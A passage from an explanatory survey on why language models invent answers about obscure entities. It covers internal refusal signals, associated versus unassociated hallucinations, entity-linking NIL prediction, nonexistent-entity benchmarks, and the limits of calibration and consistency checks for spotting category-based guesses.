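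Kazei searched 32,768 features for any that distinguish refusals from wrong answers. Several were associated with refusals, covering hedging, apologies, official-sounding language and the word "as", which usually began the model's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff..."). The features most associated with wrong answers reflected the topic or the phrasing, and none marked an answer as invented. Kazei concludes that inventing an answer behaves like an ordinary attempt to answer, except that the fact is missing.

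The results of steering the model fit this conclusion. Steering it strongly towards refusal made nearly all of its wrong answers begin with refusal words, but only about 30% became complete refusals, and the rest still went on to give an answer. Steering it away from refusal turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of right answers unchanged. So the model had not been refusing questions it could answer correctly, and the signal controlled how a reply began more than its content.

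This model answers by default and needs an extra signal to refuse, the reverse of what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude. Kazei suggests that the default depends on how developers train a model after pretraining. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, for example, refused 97.5% of the recent questions that it failed to answer correctly.

The search does not rule out a signal elsewhere, because it covered one layer and one set of features, which captured only about half of the variation in the model's representations. Other models may also carry more information about their own errors. On the PopQA question set, Llama's internal state was about 25 percentage points better than the question's wording at predicting whether the model would answer correctly. For Qwen3-1.7B, the difference was about 4 points.

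### Wrong answers that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal signals mainly show whether it is drawing on something it learned about the subject, not whether its answer is true. For example, a model may correctly say that Barack Obama worked in Chicago and wrongly say that he was born there. Both answers use the strong link between Obama and Chicago. If the model says that Brenda Johnston, about whom it knows nothing, was born in Portland, it has no such link to use.

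To separate these two kinds of error, they put 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They then blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and higher for more different ones. They called a wrong answer an *associated hallucination* if this change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an *unassociated hallucination* if it was smaller. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

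Associated hallucinations resembled correct answers at every stage: the subject's representation was about as strong, and attention carried about as much information from it to the last position. For unassociated hallucinations, both were weaker, and the model spread its probability over more candidates. Unassociated hallucinations made up 94% of answers about the people with the fewest Wikipedia readers, compared with 34% for the most popular people. Associated hallucinations rose from 1% to 14% between the same groups.

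Cheang and colleagues then tested how well various detectors distinguish each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the results for Llama. Each score is the probability that the detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the detector uses | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
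| Representation of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Representation of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Page views alone scored 0.87 at detecting unassociated hallucinations, close to the 0.93 of the best detector that uses the model's internal states. Much of what the internal detectors pick up may therefore be how well known the person is.

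Training the model to refuse had the same difficulty. The researchers trained Llama on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, replacing the wrong answers with refusals, and on 1,000 unchanged correct answers. It then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated hallucinations, it refused only 33% of new questions of that type. They explain that unassociated hallucinations have similar internal representations, so the model can learn a common pattern, while each associated hallucination mostly reflects its own subject.

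### Where do category-based guesses fit?

Cheang and colleagues sort only wrong answers into types, so a guess that happens to be right counts as a "factual association", just as a recalled fact does. The type given to a wrong guess depends on where the category behind the guess came from.

If the model guesses from the question alone, blocking the name changes little, and the guess is an unassociated hallucination. If it guesses from something it has learned about the entity, as Claude seems to have done with Karpathy, blocking the name removes that information, so the guess is likely to count as associated.

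A guess based on a cue in the name is harder to classify. If a model says that Tornavik is in Sweden because of how the name ends, blocking the name removes the reason for the answer, so the probabilities may change a lot even though the model has learned nothing about Tornavik. The test measures whether an answer depends on the name, but a name can both suggest a category and identify one entity.

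With the made-up sports scores, such a guess could fall on either side of the threshold. If blocking a name removes exactly the points it added, the divergence, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.44 for Michael Jordan and 0.25 for the unknown player with an Indian name. With Jordan's value as the threshold, the cricket guess counts as unassociated. But if the name added 5 points to cricket instead of 3, the divergence would be 0.61 and the guess would count as associated. A strong name cue can therefore affect an answer more than a recalled fact does.

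The experiments with real models don't show which is more common. Cheang and colleagues left out citizenship because models can often guess it from a name, and Poerner and colleagues removed such questions from LAMA for the same reason. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, blocking the subject barely affected the heuristics examples, which suggests that many guesses would count as unassociated. But those examples also included guesses that never depended on the name.

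Even if most of these guesses are unassociated, a detector trained to separate true answers from false ones may miss them. If a model guesses "no station" for 100 small coastal towns and 80 of them have none, the training data will label 80 guesses as correct and 20 as hallucinations, although the model produced them all in the same way.

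## Can a model tell which entity is meant, and that it knows nothing about it?

One can check whether the model has learned anything about the entity, instead of trying to detect wrong answers. Researchers have worked on a version of this problem for more than two decades in *entity linking*, the task of matching a mention of an entity in a text to its entry in a knowledge base. When no entry fits, the correct output is NIL ("nothing"), and deciding when to output it is called *NIL prediction*.

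*Neural Entity Linking* (Sevgili, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2020) uses the name Scott Young as an example. Wikipedia has entries for an American football player, a Welsh footballer and a writer of that name. To match a name to an entry, an entity linker lists candidates, scores how well each fits the context, and picks the one with the highest score. In a report on a Welsh football match, the Welsh footballer should score highest. But another Scott Young, who plays cricket for the Scottish club Stenhousemuir, has no entry. When a local paper mentions him in a report on the club, the linker should output NIL, meaning that no entry matches.

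### Four ways to decide that no entry fits

Linkers usually make this decision in one of four ways, and each has its own weakness.

The simplest linkers output NIL when they find no candidates. This works for a name that no entry shares, but the cricketer has three namesakes, so these linkers would find candidates and not output NIL. Nicknames can cause the opposite error. A linker that searches entry titles for "Big Blue" will find the Big Blue Trail but not IBM, which has that nickname. If no title matched, the linker would output NIL even though IBM has an entry.

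Other linkers output NIL when the best candidate falls below a threshold. Many of them turn the scores into probabilities, where candidate *i* with score *s*ᵢ gets exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ). This compares the candidates only with each other. If the footballer is a bad fit for the cricket report and scores −3, but the other two candidates score −8 each, the footballer still gets a probability of about 99%. A threshold on the score itself avoids this, but the same threshold has to suit every name and every kind of text.

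In *Learn to Not Link*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested linkers with a score threshold on news articles. One article carries the byline of Peter Blackburn, a journalist, but the knowledge base lists only a bishop, a politician and a badminton player of that name. A strong linker found the right entry for 83% of the listed entities but identified only 45% of the unlisted ones as unlisted. Its overall accuracy was 80%, compared with 87% when the test left out unlisted entities. When the researchers also trained the linker to predict and compare broad types, such as person or place, it identified 59% of the unlisted entities.

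Some linkers add a NIL entry to the list they choose from. The cricketer and the journalist then share that entry, which has no description to compare with the text, so the linker has to learn from examples when to choose it. Good examples are scarce. Two of the three older datasets that Zhu and colleagues examined have no unlisted entities. In the third, they checked 300 mentions labelled NIL and found that about 10% should have had a link, including a mention of "EU".

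The fourth method is a separate classifier that uses the best candidate's score and other features to accept or reject the link. It learns patterns of missing entries from its training texts, and these may not hold elsewhere. *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (2025) reports that such classifiers generally fail to transfer to different kinds of text. A simple rule based on how far a score deviates from the mean worked better on historical documents.

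### How many entities have no entry?

Unlisted entities account for about 20% of mentions in the news articles that Zhu and colleagues used, but a much higher share in Wikipedia's lists and tables. *NASTyLinker* (Heist and Paulheim, 2023) gives the example of James Lake, a name that appears in four Wikipedia lists for four different entities: a lake in Ontario, a lake in Montana, a musician and a soap-opera character. Only the lake in Ontario has its own article. Comparing broad types would rule out that article for the musician but not for the lake in Montana.

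NASTyLinker groups mentions that seem to refer to the same thing and matches each group to at most one known entity. If no known entity is close enough, it treats the group as a new entity. Heist and Paulheim ran it on 38 million mentions from Wikipedia lists, 18.7 million of which had no link. It classified 13.4 million of those unlinked mentions, or roughly 70%, as referring to new entities. By its count, there were 7.6 million of these entities, more than the 5.8 million that had an article.

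A manual check supports this estimate. Heist and Paulheim inspected 100 random mentions without a link, of which 94 were usable. They judged 71 of the 94 to be unlisted, and the program had recognised 64 of the 71.

The groups for unlisted entities contained 1.7 mentions on average, so a language model trained on these lists might see such a name once or twice, with very little about the entity. For example, the list of lakes in Powell County, Montana, gives James Lake's coordinates and elevation. A model could learn from this that James Lake is a lake, but not whether fishing is allowed there.

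### Famous namesakes, merged people and bare types

A linker or a language model can fail to identify an entity in several ways, and most of them do not lead to a category-based guess.

A model may choose a more famous namesake. Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues (2021) call this *entity overshadowing* in *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*. Unlike in knowledge overshadowing, the entities have to share a name. The paper's test, ShadowLink, uses short passages from the web about 904 pairs of entities that share a name, such as Michael Jordan the basketball player and Michael Jordan the scientist. Each passage uses only the shared name.

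The best of eight entity linkers had an F-score, which combines precision and recall, of only 0.35 on the less common entities. REL, one of the newest, scored 0.54 on the common entities and 0.21 on the less common ones that share their names. It scored 0.91 on rare entities with mostly unambiguous names, so rarity alone doesn't explain the low score. Two people scored about 0.95 on both the common and less common entities, but their task was easier because they chose between two entries and the researchers dropped passages that either of them found ambiguous.

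Provatorova and colleagues also tested which entity each linker chooses by default, by putting each name into sentences that give no clue to which entity is meant, such as "This reminded me of [name] today." For three of the four linkers analysed this way, most errors on overshadowed entities repeated the default, so the linkers had made little use of the context. This default also reflects a prior, but over the entities that share a name rather than the values of an attribute.

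The list of candidates may itself favour well-known entities. To test a method that relies more on context, *Focusing on Context is NICE* (2022) removed every ShadowLink case in which REL's candidate list lacked the right entity. This left 614 common entities but only 491 overshadowed ones.

Language models have the same bias. *To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 49 names that can refer to a company or to something else, such as Boeing, Amazon and Jaguar. All the models could describe both meanings when asked about each directly. When asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as a date of birth, they chose the right meaning 85% of the time if it was their default and 75% if it was not. None of them interpreted "Boeing" as a person when asked for Boeing's date of birth. Even when the question specified "a person Boeing", Mixtral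 replied that Boeing is a corporation. The best of these models, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, so current models may do better.

A model may also merge several people into one. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes how to prompt models to write biographies that mix up people with the same name, using 500 names shared by an average of 4.6 people each in Wikipedia. Each claim in such a biography can be true of someone with that name, even if no single person fits them all. A fact-checker who looked up each claim separately, without checking which person it concerned, might find no error.

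Finally, a model may work out what kind of thing an entity is but know nothing else about it. The three failures lead to different answers. Suppose Norway has a larger town also called Tornavik, whose railway station appears in many guidebooks, and someone asks about the station in the Swedish Tornavik.

| Failure | Possible answer | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the namesake | "Yes, the station is near the harbour." | Text about the Norwegian town |
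| Merging | "Tornavik, on the Swedish coast, has a station near the harbour." | Text about both towns |
| Knowing only the type | "No, Tornavik has no station." | What is typical of small coastal towns in Sweden |

Only the answer from the type is a category-based guess. Choosing the namesake and merging the towns both involve recalling facts about the wrong entity, and these facts may be untypical of its type. The distinction is less clear when many entities share part of a name. If a model says that someone called Jean is French, it may have confused that person with one particular Jean, or it may be guessing from the name because its training data mentions thousands of French people called Jean.

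Models can struggle to identify even an entity's type. *All Entities are Not Created Equal* (Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues, 2024) tested models on detailed types, such as "politician" or "ex-president" for Barack Obama, and used the number of Google results to estimate how common each entity is. Most methods did worse on rarer entities, and the drop appeared at every size of Qwen3 model tested. The drop may have causes other than rarity, since the rarest quarter of entities includes long phrases such as "the Baton Rouge police chief and the serial murder task force", while the most common quarter includes "the film". If models assign vaguer or wrong types to rare entities, they will base their guesses on the wrong category prior.

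### Language models have no NIL entry

An entity linker can output NIL when a name matches no entry in its list. A language model has no such list, so "I don't know" is one possible continuation of the text and competes with every plausible answer. The model's internal features that respond to familiar names only partly substitute for checking a list.

The problem persists when researchers use language models as linkers. *Contextual Augmentation for Entity Linking using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the model occasionally named Wikipedia entries that do not exist. In *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking*, language models that had the option of answering NIL did worse than a simpler linker with a good rule for NIL. In the system from *It's All About the Confidence* (2026), the model first answers yes or no to whether any candidate fits and only then picks one, whereas an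 ordinary question to a chatbot does not include that first step.

### Questions about things that do not exist

If a thing does not exist, a model cannot have learned anything about it, so any specific answer must come from somewhere else. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, used this to test 23 models, and built 62,411 names of non-existent things in three steps:

1. For technical terms, they replaced half the words of a real term with other words, some of them blends. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", with a first word made from "enteric" and "macromolecule".
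2. For entities, they joined a common pattern to a rarer word or phrase, which gave names like "Battle for Wagner" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They left out the names of people for privacy.
3. They searched for each name in a collection of 3.4 billion documents and discarded the 28% that appeared anywhere.

They asked whether each thing exists, what it is or means, and what date and place are associated with it. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply was an abstention, and any other reply counted as a hallucination.

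Six fairly small models answered questions about all the names. On average, they hallucinated in 16.2% of replies when asked whether the thing exists and 33.4% when asked what it means. Across all four questions, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The table shows the rates for some of the models on a sample of 1,200 entities.

| Model | Does it exist? (%) | What is it? (%) | When? (%) | Where? (%) |
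|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 86 | 77 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5 | 62 | 56 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 15 | 67 | 48 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 38 | 26 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 | 19 | 11 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9 | 31 | 14 | 28 |

Jung and Gonen explain the gap by what the questions presuppose. "When was X first introduced?" assumes that X exists, and the models mostly answered as if it did. GPT-OSS usually said a made-up festival wasn't real when asked directly, but gave a location for it four times in five. The gap may overstate how well models can detect their own ignorance, though, because a model that answered "no" to every question about existence would get a perfect score.

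Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Llama 3 70B gave a place for 36% of the entities, compared with 4% for the 8B version. The low rates have a drawback, since Llama 3.1 8B also abstained relatively often on things that do exist. The tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Jung and Gonen also note that commercial chatbots often search the web first, which in many cases helps them abstain.

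Many of these hallucinations are probably category-based guesses, because the names contain strong cues. A reader who had never heard of the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival would also say that it shows short films in Melbourne. Category-based guessing doesn't explain other replies. Gemma 3 12B placed the non-existent "Delta Air train crash" in North Tarrytown, New York, and nothing about air or train crashes in general suggests that town. One reply to a question about "deathinducing excitation" was closer to choosing a namesake, because it described the death-inducing signaling complex, which is real and has a similar name.

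### When is a reply an abstention?

Jung and Gonen sort abstentions into five forms. A model may:

- say that it is uncertain or has no information
- suggest that the user meant something else
- ask for more context
- take the name apart and guess what it could mean
- decline to give the detail while assuming that the thing exists

When a model interprets the parts of a name, it produces a labelled guess, such as "The name suggests a short film festival in Melbourne." Without "the name suggests", the same content would count as a hallucination, so the benchmark gives credit for the label, unlike ordinary right-or-wrong scoring. But it also gives credit to a model that declines to date a festival and still treats the festival as real. The sorting is only rough, since agreement was at most moderate, both between the judge model and people and among people themselves.

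An abstention can also contain false or invented claims. Jung and Gonen found them in 11 of the 64 abstentions they read. When asked about the "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that it was not widely known, then described a 2017 collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport, which was also made up.

Real but obscure entities matter more to most users than invented ones. Jung and Gonen compared the invented names with real names that were either rare (at most 15 appearances in the document collection) or common (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question and dataset, the abstention rate for invented names had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate for rare names and 0.31 with the rate for common names. The forms of abstention for invented names were also much more like those for rare names than those for common names.

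This is good evidence that models treat an obscure festival much as they treat one that does not exist. But as with the fictional software packages, the hallucination rates do not measure how often models are wrong about real entities, because a guess about a real entity is often right.

### Knowing both facts and still confusing two people

A wrong answer about an entity does not show that the model lacked the fact. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Scientist QA, part of a larger test called TrapQA. Each question gives a description that fits two scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles, plus one fact that rules out one of them. For example, a model has to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein for a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did *not* formulate special relativity.

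They also asked about the deciding fact in a separate question for each scientist. In another version of the test, they put both profiles in the prompt. The table gives the results for 2,925 questions, with web search turned off.

| Model | Errors with names only (%) | Errors with profiles (%) | Errors with names only where both separate answers were right (% of errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9 | 0.2 | 61 |
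| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2 | 0 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2 | 3.4 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6 | 0 | 45 |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8 | 0 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3 | 0 | 53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5 | 0 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.2 | 0 | 80 |

The models hardly ever failed when given the profiles, so they could make the comparison. When given only the names, they often chose the wrong scientist despite answering both separate questions correctly. They got both separate questions wrong in at most 5.5% of errors. Gemini's low rates should be treated with some caution because Gemini helped write the questions.

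Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to strong associations, like the one between special relativity and Einstein, which can outweigh the word "not". Fame alone does not explain the errors, because every model made fewer of them when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. The researchers could not inspect the models or their training data, so the role of associations remains a hypothesis. Some right answers to the separate questions may also have been guesses, in which case the table overstates the models' knowledge.

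These errors are almost the reverse of a category-based guess, because the model seems to have learned the relevant facts about both individuals but does not use them. Hu and colleagues exclude made-up answers that come from missing knowledge, so Scientist QA and PhantomBench cover different failures.

### What would NIL mean for a single attribute?

For each mention, an entity linker decides whether the knowledge base has an entry for the entity or not (NIL). This is too coarse for a language model, which may recognise an entity, as Claude recognised Andrej Karpathy, without having learned the fact in question. The decision has to be about both the entity *e* and the attribute *A*. NIL would then mean that the model has learned nothing about *e* that determines the value of *A*.

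In a knowledge base, this is easy to check. The entry for a town may have nothing under "railway station", and a search then returns nothing. A language model fills the same gap with the category prior, which makes the linkers' methods hard to transfer:

- The model never runs out of candidates, because the category always supplies some values, here "yes" and "no".
- A threshold on probability would accept "no station", which the category makes likely. The score would have to measure what the model has learned about Tornavik beyond its category.
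- A special NIL answer or a separate classifier needs training examples. Their labels would have to record whether the model had learned the fact, not whether its answer was right.

NIL for an attribute means that the model has not learned the value. It must be kept separate from the claim that the attribute has no value, as in "The festival has no fixed date." Jung and Gonen put both in one category, for replies that decline to give a detail but assume that the thing exists. Such replies were more common for well-known things, where the models often seemed to treat the question as inapplicable.

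A NIL result should not always end the reply, either. For a linker, NIL means there is no entry to return, but a model that has learned nothing about Tornavik's trains can still give the typical answer and label it as a guess. It can also mention related facts it has learned, such as that the town is on a small island.

In Scientist QA, a check of the model's stored knowledge would find the fact about Einstein and accept the answer, even if the model had not used that fact. An attribute-level NIL would therefore have to depend on what the model used to produce the answer.

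## Why does good calibration not reveal a category-based guess?

Readers could recognize a model's guesses if it gave low confidence whenever it had learned nothing about the entity. A well-calibrated model would do this for a stranger's birthday but not for whether a town has a railway station, because a guess from a strong category prior is usually right and should get high confidence.

### Two perfectly calibrated models

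To measure calibration, researchers put all predictions with the same stated probability into one group and check how often they came true. Suppose group *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *N* predictions, each with a stated probability of *p*ₖ, and a share *o*ₖ of them came true. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the two:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) |*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ|

The *Brier score* looks at each prediction separately. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If *o* is the share of all predictions that came true, the Brier score splits into three parts:

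Brier score = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*o*ₖ − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*)

- *Calibration* is the squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed shares.
- *Resolution* is how much the observed shares differ between groups. It lowers the score, because it means that the model separates likely cases from unlikely ones.
- *Uncertainty* depends only on how common the predicted outcome is, so it is the same for every model.

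Suppose 80 of 100 small coastal towns have no railway station, and two models give the probability that each town has none. Model A has learned nothing about any of the towns and gives 80% for all of them. Model B has learned the answer for 50 towns, and gives 100% for the 40 that have no station and 0% for the 10 that have one. It gives 80% for the other 50 towns, 40 of which have no station.

| | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
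|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Model A's squared error is 0.2² = 0.04 on each of the 80 typical towns and 0.8² = 0.64 on each of the 20 atypical ones, for an average of 0.16. Model B makes no error on half the towns and has the same average squared error as Model A on the rest. Both models are perfectly calibrated and differ only in resolution.

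Tests of language models usually score a model's confidence in its own answer, which makes the difference in resolution harder to see. Model B answers correctly for 90 towns, so its uncertainty term falls to 0.09 and its resolution to 0.01, but its Brier score is still 0.08. Model B is also more accurate than Model A, but a model can become more accurate either by learning more facts or by guessing better.

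### What a single score hides

Model A gives the same 80% confidence whether its answer about a town is right or wrong. *Grouping loss* is the error that results from giving the same confidence to answers with different chances of being right.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, and 80% of its answers are right. In all the others, it confuses minutes with hours. The expected calibration error is zero, but anyone who knew which questions involved this conversion could predict every mistake.

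They divide the Brier score into noise that nobody could predict, grouping loss, and errors in the confidence values. *Recalibration*, the usual remedy for poor calibration, replaces each confidence value with a better one, so it can correct only the last of these. If the model had given every answer 0.9, lowering this to 0.8 would improve its Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 is all grouping loss. Model A's score is also all grouping loss, since whether a town has a station is not a matter of chance. Recalibration can't reduce it, because all 100 towns would get the same new number in place of 80%.

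Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, measured grouping loss in language models. They asked the models when people were born, who founded businesses and who composed songs, with around 10,000 questions of each type. They calculated confidence from how well a model's repeated answers agreed. For birth years, the confidence of the small model Mistral-7B was close to its accuracy overall. Its calibration was also satisfactory for American and French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

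Ordinary recalibration did not solve this problem. For LLaMA-7B's answers about composers, it cut the calibration part of the Brier score from 0.256 to 0.002, but the estimated grouping loss rose from 0.047 to 0.088. Chen and colleagues then sorted the questions into eight groups using the model's internal representation of each one, and recalibrated each group separately. The grouping loss fell to 0.009.

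These figures are lower bounds, because the method detects only differences between the groups it finds. If it sorted the 100 towns by region and the share of towns with a station was the same in every region, it would find no grouping loss in Model A, although the true figure is 0.16.

The models in that study are old and small. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) also reports substantial grouping loss when language models answered questions, with less in larger models. We would expect this if larger models have learned more about individual entities, but better guesses from finer categories could have the same effect.

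### Why smaller groups never reach the individual

A model might be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states, yet look well calibrated because the errors cancel out. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, give this example to argue for *multicalibration*, which requires a model to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. For each group *g* and each confidence *p*:

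P(answer is right | confidence = *p*, question is in *g*) = *p*

The groups can overlap, so Tornavik could count as both a Swedish town and an island town. To achieve multicalibration, a program finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest error, shifts those scores to match the observed accuracy, and repeats until the remaining errors are small.

Detommaso and colleagues tried several versions of this method on four language models and six question sets. They formed groups by clustering similar questions or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it was about mathematics. On TriviaQA, ordinary recalibration lowered the average Brier score from 0.280 to about 0.20, and their best multicalibration method lowered it to 0.197. On MathQA, using groups gave almost no further improvement. So most of the improvement came from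 correcting overall confidence.

Better-chosen groups can help more. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, added groups based on the reasoning that Qwen3-8B wrote before answering, such as whether it expressed doubt or revised an earlier claim. Among answers about computer security given 70–80% confidence, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, which looks well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% when it had not. The sample is small, with 53 answers in the more accurate group. The new groups also lowered the Brier score on all four question sets, by 4.5–15.0% compared with using topics alone.

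The gain was smallest on PopQA, which asks for facts about named entities and is the closest of the four to the questions about towns. A strong category prior may not lead a model to express doubt or generate a second answer when it guesses.

Answers based only on a group are still guesses, even when the group improves the predictions. Suppose Model C has learned only which of two districts each of the 100 towns is in. In the north, 48 of 50 towns have no station, and in the south, 32 of 50 have none. Model C gives every northern town a 96% chance of having no station and every southern town a 64% chance. It is calibrated in both districts, and its Brier score is 0.134, better than Model A's 0.16. But it has learned nothing about any particular town's trains. It also does worse than Model A on the two northern towns that do have a station, because it gives the wrong answer with 96% confidence.

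Smaller groups would lower the score further, but only giving every town its own group would guarantee the best possible prediction for each. As Detommaso and colleagues point out, a model generally cannot learn this without seeing every case. To calibrate a group that contains only Tornavik, someone would have to look up whether Tornavik has a station, which would make the model's guess unnecessary.

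### Guesses that pass a confidence threshold

Many systems use confidence to decide whether to show an answer or send it for checking. In the rule Dey and colleagues use, showing a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and checking an answer has a penalty of *c*, so the system should show any answer with a confidence of at least 1 − *c*. If the penalty for checking is 0.25, the threshold is 75%.

With this threshold, the system shows all 100 of Model A's answers, including the 20 wrong ones. This still costs less than checking every answer, since the 20 errors cost 20 and the checks would cost 25. But a reader can't tell from the rule whether the model knew anything about a particular town. The system also shows all of Model B's answers, so the 50 it recalled look the same as the 50 it guessed.

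A threshold of 85% would separate them. The system would show none of Model A's answers and only the 50 recalled ones from Model B. This works only because the category prior is below the threshold. If 95 of every 100 towns had no station, guesses made with 95% confidence would pass, while an answer recalled with only 80% confidence would be held for checking. Raising the threshold enough to stop the guesses would hold back even more recalled answers.

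When many answers have nearly the same score, a threshold also tends to accept or reject them together. Dey and colleagues saw this on mathematics problems with a threshold of 0.9. After one recalibration, a Qwen model's highest score fell from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of its answers that passed fell from 73% to zero.

### When repeated answers agree

Researchers can ask a model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree, instead of asking for its confidence. Kalai and colleagues tried a remedy that relies on such agreement, in which the model answers twice. But a strong category prior can also make the answers agree.

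Suppose a model gives "no station" a probability of 80%. Researchers often sample at a *temperature* of 0.5, which squares the probabilities of the possible answers and rescales them to add up to 1. This raises the probability of "no station" to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%, and the chance of getting that answer in all 15 of 15 samples is about 40%. If the model starts with a probability of 95%, that chance is about 96%, even though the model has learned nothing about the town.

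Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers of this kind, which they call *self-consistent errors*. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 samples at that temperature all meant the same as the model's preferred answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as model size increased, while other errors became much rarer.

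They then tested how well several methods could tell errors from correct answers in four models. One method, *semantic entropy*, measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82–0.92 for inconsistent errors but only 0.36–0.54 for self-consistent ones. A *probe*, a small network trained to predict errors from the model's internal state, did better, scoring 0.75–0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.86–0.96 on inconsistent ones when trained and tested on the same question set.

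Tan and colleagues leave the cause of these errors open, but suggest common misconceptions in the training data as one possible cause. Category-based guesses are another, though one result suggests they are not the main one. Llama3.1-70B made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. If both models had been guessing from the same strong prior, they should have agreed more often. But the larger model may have known many of the answers, so the result does not rule out guessing.

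A second model can therefore help catch such errors. Adding a probe of another model's internal state improved detection in all four models. But if the second model has also learned nothing about Tornavik, it will probably make the same guess.

### Predictors that recognise the question

Probes often predict a model's errors well, and researchers have taken this as evidence that the model has some awareness of what it knows. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) argue in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that much of this success comes from recognising the kind of question.

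For example, Llama 3 8B answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions in the Mintaka set correctly, but only 40% of those that asked for a number. A probe can exploit this difference without detecting anything about what the model has learned. Flaws in a question set can have the same effect. Daniel Bernoulli worked in both mathematics and physics, but the set lists only "physics" as his field, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. A probe can then learn that answers to questions about people's fields often count as wrong.

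Seo and colleagues estimate the size of this effect with a measure called AQE, for *Approximate Question-side Effect*:

1. They train a probe on Llama's internal state to predict whether its answer will be right, before it has written the answer.
2. They give each question to sBERT, a much smaller model with 22.7 million parameters that turns text into a list of numbers, and train a second probe on those numbers to predict whether *Llama* will be right. This probe has no access to Llama's internal state, and its score is the AQE.
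3. They subtract the AQE from the score of the probe on Llama. What is left is their estimate of how much Llama's awareness of its own knowledge contributes.

The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B on two question sets. In the last row, the training and test questions come from different subject areas. A score of 0.5 is again chance level.

| Question set | Probe on Llama | Question alone (AQE) | Difference |
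|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| HotpotQA | 0.806 | 0.684 | 0.122 |
| ParaRel, new subject areas | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |

The question alone accounts for about 84% of the probe's advantage over chance on ParaRel and about 60% on HotpotQA. When the test questions came from new subject areas, the probe on Llama did much worse, but a larger share of its remaining success came from Llama's internal state.

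The subtraction is only approximate because it assumes that information about the question and information about the model simply add together, but the two overlap. sBERT also receives the entity's name and may encode whether the entity is famous or which country the name suggests. Seo and colleagues assume that such a small model contains very little knowledge about the world. If it does have information about some names, AQE removes more than the effect of the question's subject and form.

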